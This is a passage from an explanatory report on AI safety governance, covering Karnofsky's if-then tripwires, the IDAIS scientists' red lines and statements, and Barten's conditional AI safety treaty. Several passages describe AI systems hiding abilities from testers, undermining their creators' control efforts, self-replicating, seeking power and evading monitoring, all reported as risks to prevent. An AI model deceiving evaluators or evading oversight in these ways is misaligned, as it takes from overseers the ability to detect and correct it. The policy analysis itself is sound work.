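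2. **Safe laboratory tasks.** This is the trial with a harmless stand-in described earlier. It gives good evidence but is slow and expensive.
3. **A human expert in the model's place.** One group of novices can exchange messages with an expert and another cannot. The results say nothing about a particular model, but they show where advice helps most, and researchers can turn the transcripts into quick automated tests.
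4. **Simple questions.** The model answers questions on chemistry or biology, or helps a person answer them. Most tests in 2024 were of this kind.

The third type could also show whether the danger is real. If novices still failed with a patient expert available to help, a model that matched the expert would be less alarming.

The simple tests are better at ruling out a dangerous capability than at confirming one. A model that cannot answer questions about biology is unlikely to replace a biologist as an adviser, but one that answers them all may still be unable to coach a novice through months of practical work. This was tolerable while the models did badly, but as they improve, a developer has to pay for the harder tests or act without knowing whether the model has the capability.

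How people run the tests can also make the results misleading. According to the primer, testers need skill and enough time to get the best out of a model, or they may underrate it. A model may also seem dangerous because it has memorised similar questions, so test designers try to keep their material off the public internet.

### The buffer and the duty to delay

Karnofsky addresses some of this uncertainty with a buffer, which starts the protections when tests suggest that the capability is near. According to the Carnegie Endowment primer, Anthropic's first policy called for testing a model each time its "effective compute", a measure of the computation behind it, had grown fourfold. The company aimed to set its warning level early enough that reaching the dangerous capability would still take a sixfold increase. If a model fell just short of the warning level in one round of tests, it might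 have used almost four times as much effective compute by the next. It would then be past the warning level but still short of the dangerous capability. The buffer therefore allows for one such near miss, provided that abilities grow with computation about as smoothly as expected. A sudden jump could use up the whole margin between two rounds.

A company that cannot meet both conditions must delay. The rule is demanding because it bans even storing the model, which reflects Karnofsky's concern that thieves could take a dangerous model as soon as it existed. A company without adequate security would probably have to stop development at the first warning signs, before building a model with the tripwire capability.

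Few companies would welcome such a delay, and Karnofsky expected the prospect to change their behaviour well beforehand. A company that expects the capability in a certain number of years can work out how many security staff it will need by then. Anthropic reported that several of its teams had greatly increased their hiring to have a reasonable chance of meeting its third safety level in time, which is some evidence that a promise can change a company's plans before the promise is tested. If companies could sell powerful models only with strong protections, they might also start to compete on the quality of those protections.

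### What Karnofsky conceded

In the Carnegie Endowment primer, Karnofsky warned against assuming that if-then commitments would be developed enough to contain extremely dangerous capabilities if these arrived within a few years. He wrote that testers would probably never be able to rule out completely that a model had a tripwire capability. The method also doesn't suit some dangers, because they build up through many small incidents that a society may handle better by noticing and reacting than by promising a response in advance.

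He partly answered the objection that nobody can foresee the most important risks by arguing that many threats call for the same protections. Strong security for model weights, for example, would probably help against dangers that no one had yet thought of. This argument is convincing for protections against theft, but less so for restrictions on users, which have to block particular kinds of advice.

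Critics of the framework doubt that a company that has raced to a tripwire will stop there. Karnofsky himself did not expect voluntary promises to keep companies from pursuing large commercial opportunities in the long run. He also expected any given capability to become cheaper to produce, so more developers would acquire it, including some that had promised nothing. Careful companies might then stop while reckless ones overtook them.

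His interim solution was an "escape clause", in which a company could reserve the right to abandon its commitment if a developer that did not follow the rules was close to building a more capable model. The Carnegie Endowment primer reproduces a stricter wording that METR had suggested. Under it, the company would need strong reason to think that others were pressing ahead with comparably dangerous models, and would first have to exhaust other ways of reducing the risk. It would then seek the American government's views and tell its staff, its board and the authorities that its work was no longer safe. While it continued that work, it would help governments impose immediate limits on all developers, including itself.

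METR's version would at least make a company admit that it was doing something dangerous, and give governments a warning they could act on. But both versions let the company judge its rivals. Two competitors with the same clause who could not see each other's progress clearly could both decide that it applied. Karnofsky thought this was probably not imminent, because the few developers likely to build the next generation of leading models had all shown interest in if-then commitments. He wrote that the framework would eventually need regulation and probably international coordination.

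In his timetable, more companies, governments and civil society groups would publish voluntary commitments over the next one or two years, and those that already had them would learn which tests and protections were practical. Formal industry standards and outside audits would follow. Policymakers could then start to write regulations based on the commitments that had worked, "imaginably as soon as two or so years from now", or about September 2026. Until then he wanted them to encourage companies and ask questions. He thought it was probably too early for a law to prescribe particular commitments.

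Britain would legislate once ministers were satisfied that the risks and remedies were well enough understood, whereas Karnofsky wanted legislation once the methods worked, even if no model had come near a tripwire. Karnofsky's law would then already contain the trigger and the response. If a model reached a tripwire before the methods were ready, the only protection would be the companies' promises.

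### Six candidate tripwires

Karnofsky explained one tripwire in the primer and proposed six in the December paper, chosen after discussions with companies, subject experts and the American and British safety institutes. He looked for capabilities that might emerge relatively soon and would create a plausible new risk to society. The protections also had to be difficult to put in place, since a company can adopt easy ones immediately. The risk had to involve either a substantial chance of a catastrophe costing more than $10 billion or a smaller but real chance of one costing more than $100 billion. The description of each capability had to be clear enough for someone to design a test around it.

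| Tripwire capability | Danger | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Advising a non-expert on a basic chemical or biological weapon | Many more people could make one | Blocking jailbreaks and theft |
| Raising a modest state weapons programme to the level of a top expert team | More states could develop advanced weapons in secret | Protections must withstand attacks by states |
| Raising a modest state's cyber operations to the level of the best intelligence services | Attacks on power and water systems, and theft of secrets | Damage is hard to estimate, and defenders may benefit as much |
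| Dramatically speeding up the discovery of serious software flaws | Attackers could overwhelm defenders | Most use might be defensive |
| Making professional persuasion far cheaper for each person persuaded | Distorted elections, and more political power for the wealthy | Restrictions might favour those who break them |
| Doing the work of a top AI company's research teams at similar cost, or otherwise greatly speeding up AI progress | New dangers could appear faster than protections | The harms are speculative and cover many fields |

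The case for the weapons tripwires rests largely on a comparison with natural pandemics, which have caused trillions of dollars in losses. Karnofsky admitted that the case for the two cyber tripwires was probably weaker. He cited the 2017 NotPetya attack, which caused an estimated $10 billion in damage, and thought many similar attacks might cost tens of billions a year, at least until defenders caught up.

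For each tripwire he outlined a "limit eval", the hardest relevant test that anyone could in principle run within a year or so. For weapons, a model might have to guide an amateur through a safe task as difficult as making the weapon. For persuasion, professionals would use the model to try to change votes at a much lower cost than television advertising or canvassing. Tests that are easier to run would then serve to show that a model could not pass the limit eval.

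A model that passed a limit eval might still lack the tripwire capability, because success in a controlled test does not guarantee success in the world. But the developer would have no practical way left to check. Karnofsky wrote that the developer should then arguably assume a strong possibility that the model has the capability, and act accordingly. Unlike the primer, his proposal gave companies a point at which to stop asking for more evidence.

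### Can people who disagree sign the same promise?

Karnofsky's main political argument, like that of Bengio and colleagues, is that people can accept a conditional rule without agreeing on when its condition will be met. He seems to be right about timing, since worried people and sceptics can both expect to benefit from such a rule. Deciding where to set the tripwire is harder.

The wording of the weapons example makes it easier for sceptics to sign, because it describes an outcome, a real chance that a novice succeeds. A sceptic who believes that laboratory work depends on practical skill no chatbot can teach would expect no model ever to meet that description, and so would expect the commitment never to require any action.

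But nobody can measure that outcome directly, so a company has to act on substitute tests with a buffer. When a model does well on biology questions, the worried person sees an approaching danger, while the sceptic sees only skill at answering biology questions. The buffer then triggers the expensive protections early, and the rule for limit evals resolves the remaining doubt in favour of caution. This is reasonable with so much at stake, but it makes the bargain worse for sceptics. Those who signed hoping to pay only for tests could end up paying for protections against a capability they still don't believe in.

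The 10 per cent figure raises a similar problem. Suppose one person thinks ten people would use such a model to attempt an attack, and another thinks a thousand would. If each attempt has a 10 per cent chance of success, the first expects one successful attack and the second expects a hundred. They could agree on everything about the model and still want very different thresholds. They may also disagree about how much good the model would do if released. Karnofsky wrote that, in principle, the expected damage protections prevent should exceed their costs, including the cost of delaying useful products. He accepted that judgement calls about likelihood and tolerance for risk would "inevitably play a large role", and he wanted the public to have a say in them.

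The company policies show how easily thresholds can differ, even among companies that already accepted the principle and were worried about the same danger. Google's first framework described a model that significantly helps a non-expert. OpenAI's "high" level described one that helps anyone with basic training, such as an introductory university course in biology. Anthropic referred to a substantial increase in risk, which it expected to come first from attackers outside government, but did not say how skilled they would be. A model could therefore have crossed one company's threshold and not another's. Karnofsky pointed out that none of the companies explained how it had arrived at its definition. Outsiders therefore could not tell whether the differences reflected different evidence or different tolerance for risk.

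The response is also harder for some companies than for others. A developer that keeps its weights private can try to meet both conditions with better security and stronger refusals. The same tripwire effectively bans a developer from publishing its weights, because users can remove the protections from a published model. In the Carnegie Endowment primer, Karnofsky acknowledged that some risks might justify stricter security for private models but not giving up the benefits of open ones. He hoped that tripwires could replace the argument over whether open models are good or bad. There was some sign of this, as representatives of Meta, the best-known company that published its weights, had said that it was working on its own "no-go lines".

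Karnofsky acknowledged that the framework would probably never be cautious enough for some of those who think the danger is enormous and imminent, and that other people doubt whether anyone can usefully weigh an innovation's costs and benefits in advance. The compromise is for the people between these groups, and it can get them to start on tests and security before they have settled the threshold.

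They are most likely to settle it for weapons, because hardly anyone disputes that the outcome would be terrible. With persuasion, they might not even agree on the direction of the response, since Karnofsky thought the best protection could in some cases be to let everyone use the model. Automated AI research is harder still, because companies are likely to pursue that capability deliberately and many people would regard it as a success. The first company to reach it might also gain a growing lead, so keeping the commitment would mean stopping when it had the most to lose.

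## Scientists in Venice call for emergency preparedness, 2024–2025

A group of Chinese and Western scientists finished a plan in Venice five days before Carnegie published Karnofsky's primer. Under the plan, developers would have to prove to a public authority that their most capable models were safe, and states would start preparing together without first agreeing on when the danger would arrive.

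The scientists met as the International Dialogues on AI Safety. Four computer scientists had convened the first meeting in October 2023, at a country house near Oxford, shortly before the Bletchley summit. According to CHAI's *Prominent AI Scientists from China and the West Propose Joint Strategy* (2023), they were Yoshua Bengio, Andrew Yao of Tsinghua University, Stuart Russell of the University of California, Berkeley, and Ya-Qin Zhang, the founder of an AI institute at Tsinghua and a former president of the Chinese internet company Baidu.

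Noema compared the series to the Pugwash conferences, where scientists from both sides of the Cold War began meeting in 1957 to discuss nuclear weapons. Those meetings helped bring about several arms control treaties, including the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Noema's editor co-founded the Berggruen Institute, which hosted the Venice meeting, so the comparison is not independent.

The Safe AI Forum, a small non-profit, runs the Dialogues. It began inside FAR.AI, an American research organisation, and became independent in 2025, according to *Safe AI Forum Spins Out From FAR.AI* (2025). The organisers state on their page, *International Dialogues on AI Safety*, that the forum takes no money from corporate AI laboratories. Its funders include two American philanthropies. Open Philanthropy's *Safe AI Forum Operating Expenses* records two grants totalling $1,167,513, and the Packard Foundation's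 *SAFE Artificial Intelligence Forum Institute* lists another $450,000 for 2025 and 2026.

Some of the signatories work at AI companies. The chief executive of Zhipu AI, the Chinese developer that joined the Seoul commitments, signed in Beijing, as did ByteDance's head of research. Zhipu's chief scientist and a researcher from Anthropic signed in Venice. The Venice signatories also included Geoffrey Hinton, the former Irish president Mary Robinson, Carnegie's president Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, the former Chinese diplomat Fu Ying, and the head of Singapore's AI safety institute.

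### The red lines that needed enforcing

The plan built on the group's meeting of March 2024, which the Safe AI Forum held with the Beijing Academy of AI, as *Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines* (2024) records. In the IDAIS statement from that meeting, the scientists proposed five red lines and described the list as incomplete:

- **Replication or improvement:** no system should be able to copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and help. This includes creating new systems of similar or greater ability.
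- **Power seeking:** no system should act to unduly increase its own power and influence.
- **Weapons:** no system should substantially increase anyone's ability to design weapons of mass destruction, or violate the conventions on biological and chemical weapons.
- **Cyberattacks:** no system should be able to carry out, on its own, attacks that cause serious financial losses or equivalent harm.
- **Deception:** no system should be able to consistently mislead its designers or regulators about its ability or likelihood to cross the other four lines.

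The last of these protects the tests, because a model that can hide its abilities could pass them and still be dangerous. A system crosses the first line as soon as it can copy itself, even if it never does, but it crosses the second only by acting.

None of these lines is precise enough to enforce, because two honest testers could disagree about what counts as "unduly" or "substantially". The scientists knew this and wanted researchers to turn the lines into practical tests before any model came close to crossing one. They also wanted governments to register large models and training runs immediately, and developers to carry the burden of proof.

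### What Venice asked states to build

In Venice in September 2024, the participants worked on how to enforce these lines. In the IDAIS statement they signed there, they ask each state to first set up a domestic authority that can detect and respond to AI incidents and catastrophic risks. These authorities would then write a global contingency plan together. In the longer term, the scientists want an international regime that prevents anyone from developing models that could pose global catastrophic risks.

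The first of the scientists' three main proposals is for emergency preparedness agreements. States would set up an international body to bring their safety authorities together and ensure that each country adopted a minimum set of measures, including model registration, disclosure of information about models, and tripwires. The scientists did not define tripwires, but they presumably meant agreed signs of danger that would trigger a planned response. Experts and safety authorities would add incident reporting and contingency plans.

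The signatories wrote that states should agree on these measures for advanced AI systems "regardless of their development timescale". They wrote that experts expect such systems within decades and that many experts think they are imminent. A registry or a contingency plan would be useful in either case.

The body would begin by coordinating, but the scientists expected its role to grow. It could later set standards and check how each country enforced them, and states could deny market access to countries that fell short. Some governments may fear that a body created to prepare for emergencies would come to control who can build or use advanced AI. Dong, a Chinese scholar, raises a similar concern in *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises*, arguing that access to a model certified under American standards depends more on geopolitical camps than on safety records.

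The second proposal, the Safety Assurance Framework, sets out what developers would have to show, with requirements that increase with a model's capabilities. Developers would need to do only limited testing on models below the early-warning thresholds, but should produce a safety case for models above them. For sufficiently advanced systems, the safety case should also cover the company itself, including its incentives and who is accountable for what. This is a sensible addition, because a good technical plan is of little use if the people carrying it out are rewarded for ignoring it.

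The scientists also wanted checks to continue after release, because AI systems that interact with one another and with users may cause problems that no test had predicted. Software could verify that the assumptions behind a safety case still held, and safely shut the model down if someone used it in conditions the case did not cover. Countries could run different versions of the framework but should work towards accepting one another's results. Otherwise, a developer might have to prove the same model safe many times, or could look for the most lenient authority.

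The scientists' third proposal is to create global funds for independent research on safety and verification, financed by governments, philanthropists and companies. In the version Noema printed, the funds would eventually reach a third of spending on AI research and development. An archived copy of the official IDAIS text has "a significant fraction" instead. In Beijing, the scientists had also asked for a third, but they wanted developers and government funders to spend it from their own AI research budgets.

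Verification methods are meant to let a state check that a developer's test results are real and that the protections in its safety case are in place, without exposing commercial or national secrets. States might later use the same methods on one another, for example to confirm that a rival had declared all its large training runs. The scientists listed independent audits, software that records what a developer has done, and mechanisms built into AI chips.

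### One model under the framework

Under the whole plan, a company that wants to train a large model would first register the training run with the national safety authority and disclose what it intends to build. The scientists wrote in Beijing that states "should" introduce such registration immediately.

During training, the company regularly tests the model for worrying capabilities, and independent auditors examine the company's staff, systems and records. States "should" require both. The early results are unremarkable and trigger no further action.

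Halfway through, the model starts to break into well-defended practice networks with little human help. Nobody has shown that it could cause serious losses by itself, so it has not clearly crossed the red line on cyberattacks, but it has passed the early-warning threshold. The company "must" demonstrate to the authority that the model will not cross the line, and it "should" do so with a high-confidence safety case.

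The company argues that its monitoring would catch any attack, and the authority sends the argument to independent experts. They find that nobody has tested the monitoring against a model that tries to evade it, and they reject the argument. The company has to stop training until it makes a better argument.

This last step is the weakest in the text, because the scientists wrote only that states "could" require independent experts to approve a safety case before further training or deployment. A country could therefore follow every "should" in the statement, receive an unconvincing safety case, and let the training continue. The word "must" applies to the developer's obligation, which means little unless a government is willing to use this optional power. The scientists also wrote only that the international community "should consider" setting up the framework as a whole.

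The text is also unclear about timing. The opening summary calls for a safety case before a developer deploys a model, while the detailed section allows states to demand approval before further training. The difference matters for the danger that most concerned the signatories, because a model that can escape human control or be stolen may do harm before it is released.

### What waits for evidence

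Most of the plan is unconditional. States would create authorities, register models, collect incident reports, write contingency plans and fund research even if every model so far had been harmless. Developers of less capable models would still run some tests. The requirement for a safety case, the expert review and the possible halt would apply only after a model's test results crossed an early-warning threshold, which could happen without an accident.

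The Venice proposal is an if-then commitment for governments. Unlike company scaling policies, it leaves the judgement to public authorities and independent experts. Karnofsky named in advance the protections a developer would need, such as security good enough to keep terrorists from stealing the weights, whereas the Venice scientists fixed the procedure and left the developer to work out which protections would persuade the reviewers. Their rule would stay usable for longer, because nobody would have to rewrite it when researchers found new protections. But a company would find it harder to prepare for a standard that amounted to convincing a panel of experts.

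The scientists doubted that anyone could yet meet such a standard, writing that "we have not yet developed the necessary science to control and safeguard" the use of very advanced AI. If a government had adopted the framework in 2024 and taken the high standard of proof literally, the first sufficiently advanced model to cross a threshold might have had no way to pass. The conditional rule would then have worked much like a moratorium on the most capable systems until the research succeeded. The research funds are therefore a necessary part of the plan, and a sceptic should consider the possibility of such a moratorium before accepting the plan. Under Britain's conditions for legislation, the same gap in the science would have counted against acting.

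The plan's strictness also depends on its thresholds, but the Venice text includes no numbers or named tests for them. Its signatories wrote that scientists still needed to reach more agreement on the risks and red lines.

### Why scientists from rival states could agree

The main reason is that the worst outcomes they feared would cross borders. If a Chinese or American system escaped control, both countries would be in danger, and a careful country would have little protection from a careless one. Yicai Global's *AI's Rapid Rise Demands Urgent Global Control, Chinese Turing Laureate Says* reports Yao's concern that people may struggle to control systems that become smarter than they are. He also thought good safety governance would let people everywhere enjoy a better life.

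The plan would initially require relatively few concessions of sovereignty or national pride. Each state's own authority would judge the developers on its territory, and foreign inspection would come later, if at all. The scientists asked states to cooperate on safety separately from their competition over capabilities. A government could then keep competing while sharing methods for preventing accidents, although safety and capabilities are hard to separate in practice. For example, a test that measures how well a model can attack computer networks is also useful to people who want the model to attack them.

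Verification also matters because rivals don't need to trust each other's promises if they can check them. The signatories noted that trusted verification methods had allowed states to make specific agreements in earlier periods of tension. They did not claim to have equivalent methods for AI, so they wanted to fund research into them.

The signatories also had much in common, which helped. Noema's editor thought the important division was between the scientists who had laid the foundations of the field and the companies now scaling it up for profit. Some signatories were company researchers, so that division is too simple, but it explains why a professor in Beijing and one in Montreal might agree more readily with each other than with a technology executive at home.

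The signatories' agreement is weaker evidence about what governments would accept. Most of the people the organisers brought together already took extreme risks seriously, and no signatory had to give up a military advantage or delay a national champion's product. The signatories could also leave the thresholds unspecified, which treaty negotiators could not do for long.

### Shanghai reports signs of the danger

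The fourth meeting took place in Shanghai from 22 to 25 July 2025, just before China's main AI conference. The participants focused on deception. According to *International Dialogues on AI Safety*, they wrote that some existing systems "already demonstrate the capability and propensity to undermine their creators' safety and control efforts", and they presented examples and case studies.

The signatories asked that developers be required to provide safety assurance, with rigorous evaluations and with monitoring before and after release. They asked states to agree on verifiable red lines for actions that AI must never take, and they wanted an international body to coordinate the standards. They also asked researchers to develop systems that are safe by design, so that developers do not have to add protections to a finished model. The signatories included Hinton, Bengio and Yao, as well as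 a co-founder of the Chinese start-up StepFun and Dan Hendrycks, an American safety researcher who advises Elon Musk's company xAI, according to Concordia AI's *Special Edition* (2025).

Concordia AI, a Beijing organisation whose chief executive also signed, thought that much of the statement repeated earlier ones. It saw the claim about existing systems as the difference, since earlier statements had mostly placed the danger in the future. If the claim is right, it is a problem for an evidence-triggered plan, because evaluations are supposed to supply the trigger and a model that deceives its testers can prevent that. The emphasis on monitoring and safe design is a reasonable response, because both rely less on a single test before release.

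The participants believed they had found early signs of behaviour they had wanted to rule out in Beijing, but they did not ask for a halt. A tendency to undermine controls in an experiment is still some way from consistently misleading regulators. But without agreed thresholds, nobody could say whether the findings were close enough to the red line to require a safety case.

### A sharper trigger in London

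The fifth meeting, in London in April 2026, produced a more specific proposal. Tsinghua IIIS's *Tsinghua experts and global AI leaders sign the IDAIS London Declaration* (2026) reports that the Safe AI Forum held the meeting with Oxford University's Martin AI Governance Initiative. The full text of the declaration appears in Tsinghua AIR's *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤:防范人工智能驱动的攻击行为对社会造成大范围危害* (2026). The signatories expected people with minimal resources to gain, within a year, some of the cyberattack capabilities that only states had previously held. They thought some damage was already likely, "as preparation has lagged".

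The scientists wanted governments and developers to set thresholds for cyber capabilities together. Any model that reached a threshold would have to be tested before deployment, and the developer would delay its release where necessary. A "legal compact" would make this binding. The delay would give defenders time to repair weaknesses. It matters most for models with published weights, because a developer cannot withdraw weights once they are public.

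This settles the response more firmly than the Venice text did, but with a milder measure. The developer would delay a release, and the signatories did not mention stopping a training run. They addressed the United States and China in particular and asked the leading AI countries to build their own capacity for evaluation. For biology, they proposed oversight levels modelled on laboratory biosafety levels. Authorities would get early access to the models of greatest concern, so that developers would not make the important judgements alone.

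Other groups have taken up parts of the same agenda. The Future Society's *Serious AI Incident Prevention Preparedness Athens 2025 Report* (2026) describes closed discussions that followed a public appeal for red lines in September 2025. Participants discussed how diplomats could establish enforceable red-line thresholds and which institutions countries need to prevent and prepare for serious incidents.

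### How far governments have followed

Ya-Qin Zhang said after the Venice meeting that many governments, including China's, had used the Dialogues' statements as a source for their policies, according to *Scientists Call for Global AI Safety Preparedness to Avert Catastrophic Risks*. He helped found the series and did not name a policy, so this is weak evidence of influence. The scientists have certainly had access to senior Chinese officials, whom they met after both the Beijing and Shanghai meetings. Hinton also met separately with Shanghai's party secretary, a member of the Politburo.

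Some Chinese proposals resemble those of the scientists in Venice. The Global AI Governance Action Plan, released at the Shanghai conference in July 2025, includes emergency response, the sharing of information about threats, and shared platforms for safety tests that countries would mutually recognise. Concordia AI cautioned that the conference had issued the plan, rather than the central government directly. It also said it was unclear how the plan would advance, because nobody had publicly identified the government bodies that would carry it out.

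China also has a counterpart to the foreign safety institutes, the China AI Safety and Development Association, a coalition of existing institutions. An official from the state planning commission confirmed at the conference that it had government support. Singer, Elmgren and Guest (2025), in *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety*, called its creation a pivotal moment but pointed to substantial domestic challenges and growing geopolitical tensions. The association could represent China in a body like that proposed at Venice, though it is not an authority that can demand a safety case.

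Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI published the closest match to the two-level design, a 2025 framework with early-warning indicators and red lines for dangers that include cyberattacks, biological weapons, deception and self-replication. A companion report gave the results of testing 18 leading models against them. Two of the laboratory's researchers had signed the Venice statement. But its director had already proposed warning lines and red lines in July 2024, two months before Venice, so the framework cannot be attributed to the Dialogues alone.

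Singapore has done the most on research. Its government organised international meetings in April 2025 and May 2026 to agree on the most important problems in safety research. The Singapore AI Safety Institute's *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) is meant to encourage public and private investment that keeps pace with AI's capabilities. A shared list of priorities may help funders choose projects, but it falls far short of a global fund.

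In a July 2026 speech, Xi Jinping called for "early warning and emergency response systems" and for measures to prevent a loss of control over AI, according to MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026), a memo that collects statements favourable to cooperation. His language was close to that of the Venice scientists. A contributor to DigiChina's *Forum* noted that this was Xi's first known mention of losing control of AI specifically, but doubted that China's leaders necessarily shared the safety researchers' fear of systems that pursue their own aims. A day before the speech, the Communist Party's main theoretical journal had published an essay that gave human control a wider meaning, which included preserving people's own judgement and power.

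## The conditional AI safety treaty, 2024–2026

Otto Barten, director of the Existential Risk Observatory, a small Dutch non-profit, proposed the Conditional AI Safety Treaty in a TIME article on 15 November 2024, ten days after Donald Trump's election victory. The treaty would oblige its signatories, which would have to include at least the United States and China, to halt any potentially unsafe training within their borders once AI came "too close to loss of control". Two months earlier, the Venice scientists had written only that states "could" make a developer wait for expert approval.

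Barten worked as an energy engineer and data scientist before co-founding the Observatory in 2021, according to the London Futurists podcast episode *The case for a conditional AI safety treaty*. The organisation mostly tries to inform the public through articles, debates and surveys. In TIME, he wrote that the treaty built on the if-then commitments that Bengio, Hinton and colleagues had recommended in *Science*.

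He turned to a treaty because he doubted that alignment, the effort to make very capable AI act on human values, would solve the problem. He wrote that alignment research has moved more slowly than AI and that people disagree about which values to give a machine. Even if one developer succeeded, its aligned system would not necessarily stop a dangerous one built by someone else.

### A broader trigger and a narrower pause

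Barten left it to the AI safety institutes to decide how close is too close. He argued that they already know how to test models and that, as public bodies, they are independent of the mostly private developers. He considered all AI in 2024 far below the level of concern. The treaty would never affect narrow systems, such as those for climate modelling or finding new medicines.

A developer could also keep building more general systems if it showed a regulator that the risk of losing control was below "say, 0.002% per year". The TIME article describes this as the threshold that society accepts for nuclear reactors. The later treaty paper sets no number for AI. It cites the American nuclear regulator's goal of keeping the chance of reactor core damage below 0.01% a year.

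Either figure would be hard to apply. Engineers can estimate a reactor's risk partly from how often pumps and valves fail, but nobody has comparable records of AI escaping human control. The possible harm is also far greater. If a loss of control killed all eight billion people, a risk of 0.002 per cent a year would mean 160,000 expected deaths a year for each model. No developer could currently prove it had met the limit, yet the limit is fairly lenient if one accepts Barten's view of what is at stake.

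Scholefield, Martin and Barten published the paper in March 2025. Barten (2025), in *New AI safety treaty paper out!*, summarised the treaty as a proposal to pause AI when the institutes determine that its risks, "including loss of control, have become unacceptable". This trigger is broader than the one in TIME because it also covers malicious use and other kinds of malfunction. A model that could guide someone through building a weapon might trigger a pause even if its developer fully controlled it.

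The pause, on the other hand, became narrower. The article called for states to halt all potentially unsafe training on their territory, whereas under the paper's provisions a finding against a model pauses only that model's development. This is easier to put into practice, since an institute can test one model more easily than it can judge how close humanity is to losing control of AI in general. But to judge a risk "unacceptable", the institutes must decide how much risk society should bear, and skill in testing models doesn't qualify anyone to decide that.

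### How the treaty would work

Scholefield and colleagues wanted the treaty to cover civilian and military models, whether companies or governments built them. They proposed starting with a compute threshold, which the institutes would set and revise. The institutes would also have to decide which computation counts towards the threshold. Researchers disagree about whether to count only a model's initial training or also the computation developers use to improve it afterwards and to run it.

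Above the threshold, auditors would examine a model during its development, at intervals the institutes approve. The institutes or other public bodies would have to run some of these tests themselves, with access to at least part of the model's inner workings. Ordinary customers can only send a model questions and read its answers, while testers with the fullest access can study its weights and retrain it to see what others might make it do.

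The institutes would then judge the risk, and could ask the developer for a safety case. If they found the risk unacceptable, the states in the treaty would have to make sure development paused. The paper's abstract gives the institutes "authority to pause development", but under the provisions the states would enforce the pause.

The wording calls for the institutes to be convinced that a model does not pose an unacceptable risk, and requires a pause if they determine that it does. The provisions don't specify whether the developer could continue if an institute found no danger but was still not convinced. Given the state of the tests, this could happen often, and much of the later dispute over the burden of proof concerns this kind of case. The provisions also don't specify whether one institute could trigger a pause alone or whether the whole network would have to agree.

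Another set of audits would examine the company, checking whether the model's weights or source code could be stolen and whether the developer had sound procedures for managing risk. Auditors would also assess its safety culture, a nuclear industry term for how far an organisation gives safety the priority it deserves. The International Atomic Energy Agency does this at nuclear plants by reading documents and interviewing staff. Scholefield and colleagues thought accredited private firms could do the same for AI, since such audits are less likely to require sensitive information.

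Companies that rent out computing power would have to check who their customers are and report how much computation each one uses, so that an authority could spot undeclared training runs. A developer that trained on its own chips would not appear in these reports, so the treaty would also require tracking the chips. Buyers and sellers would report their transactions, and officials would study customs and financial records and look for data centres by satellite or by their electricity use.

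Inspectors could make routine visits, or demand a "challenge inspection" when they suspected a breach, as they can under the Chemical Weapons Convention. Scholefield and colleagues suggest that an international body might do the inspecting, to reduce suspicion between states. They consider customs and financial intelligence the most feasible of these methods, followed by remote sensing and inspections, and finally devices built into chips.

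Several rival plans would let a joint international laboratory build models that nobody else may build. Scholefield and colleagues include no such exemption. This closes a possible loophole but also removes one of the incentives that other researchers had hoped would attract talented staff.

### Where oversight would start

The paper sets no compute threshold, but it compares those in other proposals. Andrea Miotti and Akash Wasil's draft treaty to prohibit dangerous AI starts at 10²¹ FLOP, Tolga Bilge's treaty at 10²³, and a certification scheme by Robert Trager and others at 10²⁴. PauseAI, which campaigns for a halt, uses 10²⁵, along with a model's parameter count and an estimate of whether its capabilities will exceed those of GPT-4.

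Existing and proposed laws set their thresholds at the top of this range or above it. In addition to the European and American thresholds already mentioned, California's SB 1047 would have set one at 10²⁶, but the governor vetoed the bill.

Epoch AI, a research group, estimates that Elon Musk's company xAI trained Grok 4 with about 5×10²⁶ FLOP. The table shows how each scheme would treat a model trained with that much compute.

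| Proposal or law | Threshold in FLOP | How many times over | Consequence for the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Miotti and Wasil | 10²¹ | 500,000 | Reserved for a multinational consortium, which they propose for models above 10²⁴ |
| Bilge | 10²³ | 5,000 | Prohibited, because it also exceeds a higher limit of 2.5×10²⁵ |
| Trager and others | 10²⁴ | 500 | The developer needs a licence |
| PauseAI | 10²⁵ | 50 | Evaluations determine whether work may continue |
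| EU AI Act | 10²⁵ | 50 | Classed as a model with systemic risk |
| Biden's order (revoked) | 10²⁶ | 5 | The developer reports to the government |
| SB 1047 (vetoed) | 10²⁶ | 5 | Covered by the bill's safety rules |

The model exceeds every threshold, so for the largest developers the choice of number matters far less than the consequence of exceeding it, which ranges from filing a report to a ban. Under the treaty of Scholefield and colleagues, a threshold anywhere in this range would bring the model under audit, and training could continue unless the institutes found an unacceptable risk. If the institutes approved a check after every 10²⁶ FLOP, they would examine the model four times during training and once at the end.

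The number matters much more for smaller developers and for inspectors. If an AI chip performs 4×10¹⁴ useful operations a second, a single chip would reach 10²¹ FLOP in about a month, and inspectors could not find every such chip. Reaching 10²⁶ FLOP in the same time would take 100,000 chips, and a facility of that size is hard to hide.

In *Is a pause enforceable?*, Barten and Koopmanschap (2026) suggest that every policy may have a breakdown point, a size of training run below which governments can no longer enforce it. They divide enforcement into three problems, one of which is preventing developers from escaping the control regime. They treat detecting hidden computing capacity as the problem that determines the breakdown point, and note that active concealment may raise that point. A treaty with a very low threshold might therefore formally cover many models but control only the largest.

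Thresholds also go out of date as algorithms improve. Miotti and Wasil want states to meet in Geneva at least once a year to revise theirs. Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler think thresholds might need revising every couple of months. A treaty conference could hardly act that often, which is a good reason to give the task to technical bodies such as the institutes.

Some researchers would add other measures, but Scholefield and colleagues report difficulties with each. For instance, there is no standard way to measure the quality of training data, and a model's capabilities are hard to predict before it exists. *AI breakout time*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that limits on computation and on capabilities are both poor ways to define a pause. It proposes setting the limit by how long a skilled team would need to break out of it.

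### Why they chose a condition

In TIME, Barten mentions PauseAI's proposal for a treaty to stop development globally, and says many people see it as politically unpalatable. The missing steps to human-level AI could take a long time, and meanwhile the technology can do a lot of good. He quotes Yann LeCun, then head of AI at Meta, who compared the debate about extinction to "worrying about turbojet safety in 1920".

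But Barten also thought that progress might come suddenly. The transformer, a design published in 2017, had made modern language models possible, and after another such breakthrough, a few months of training might be enough to reach human-level AI. States could not negotiate a treaty in that time, so he wanted them to agree on one beforehand and leave it inactive until the institutes raised the alarm.

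Scholefield and colleagues also suspect, less hopefully, that people may respond only to concrete harm. They therefore recommend starting with measures that need no treaty, such as incident reports, security audits and customer checks by cloud providers. These would build evidence and political support, and a treaty could follow.

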